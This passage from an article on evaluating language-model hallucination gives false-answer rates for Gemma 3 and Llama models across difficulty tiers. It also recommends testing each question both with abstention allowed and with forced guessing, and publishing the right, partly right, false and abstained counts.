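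| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 7 | 50 | 74 | 92 | 90 | 89 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 2 | 36 | 64 | 85 | 93 | 91 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 20 | 42 | 24 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 7 | 23 | 22 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

In the second and third tiers, larger models gave far fewer false answers in both families because they knew many more of the facts. In the sixth tier, none of the models knew much, and size made little difference to the number of false answers. An average over all the tiers would hide this difference between them, and a test of only the hardest questions would show little benefit from size.

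The Llama models gave most of their false answers in the third tier at 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, but in the seventh at 70 billion. A model trained to decline may be most likely to make mistakes just beyond the facts it knows well, and that boundary moves outward as models grow. The differences are small in the largest model, however, and Li sorted the questions by which models could answer them, not by how often the facts appear in text.

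Researchers should also ask every question twice, once allowing the model to abstain and once telling it to give its best guess. The second set of answers helps show how much the model can recall when it doesn't abstain. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini answered few additional questions correctly when told to guess, so it had mostly abstained on questions it couldn't answer correctly. The same test on Claude Sonnet 4 might give a very different result.

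People should check a sample of the grades at every model size and in every frequency band, because grading mistakes may differ between a small model's garbled answers and a large model's fluent ones. The published results should show how many answers were right, partly right, false or abstentions for each model and band. Readers could then calculate all four measures and the share of attempted answers that are false, and choose their own penalty for false answers.
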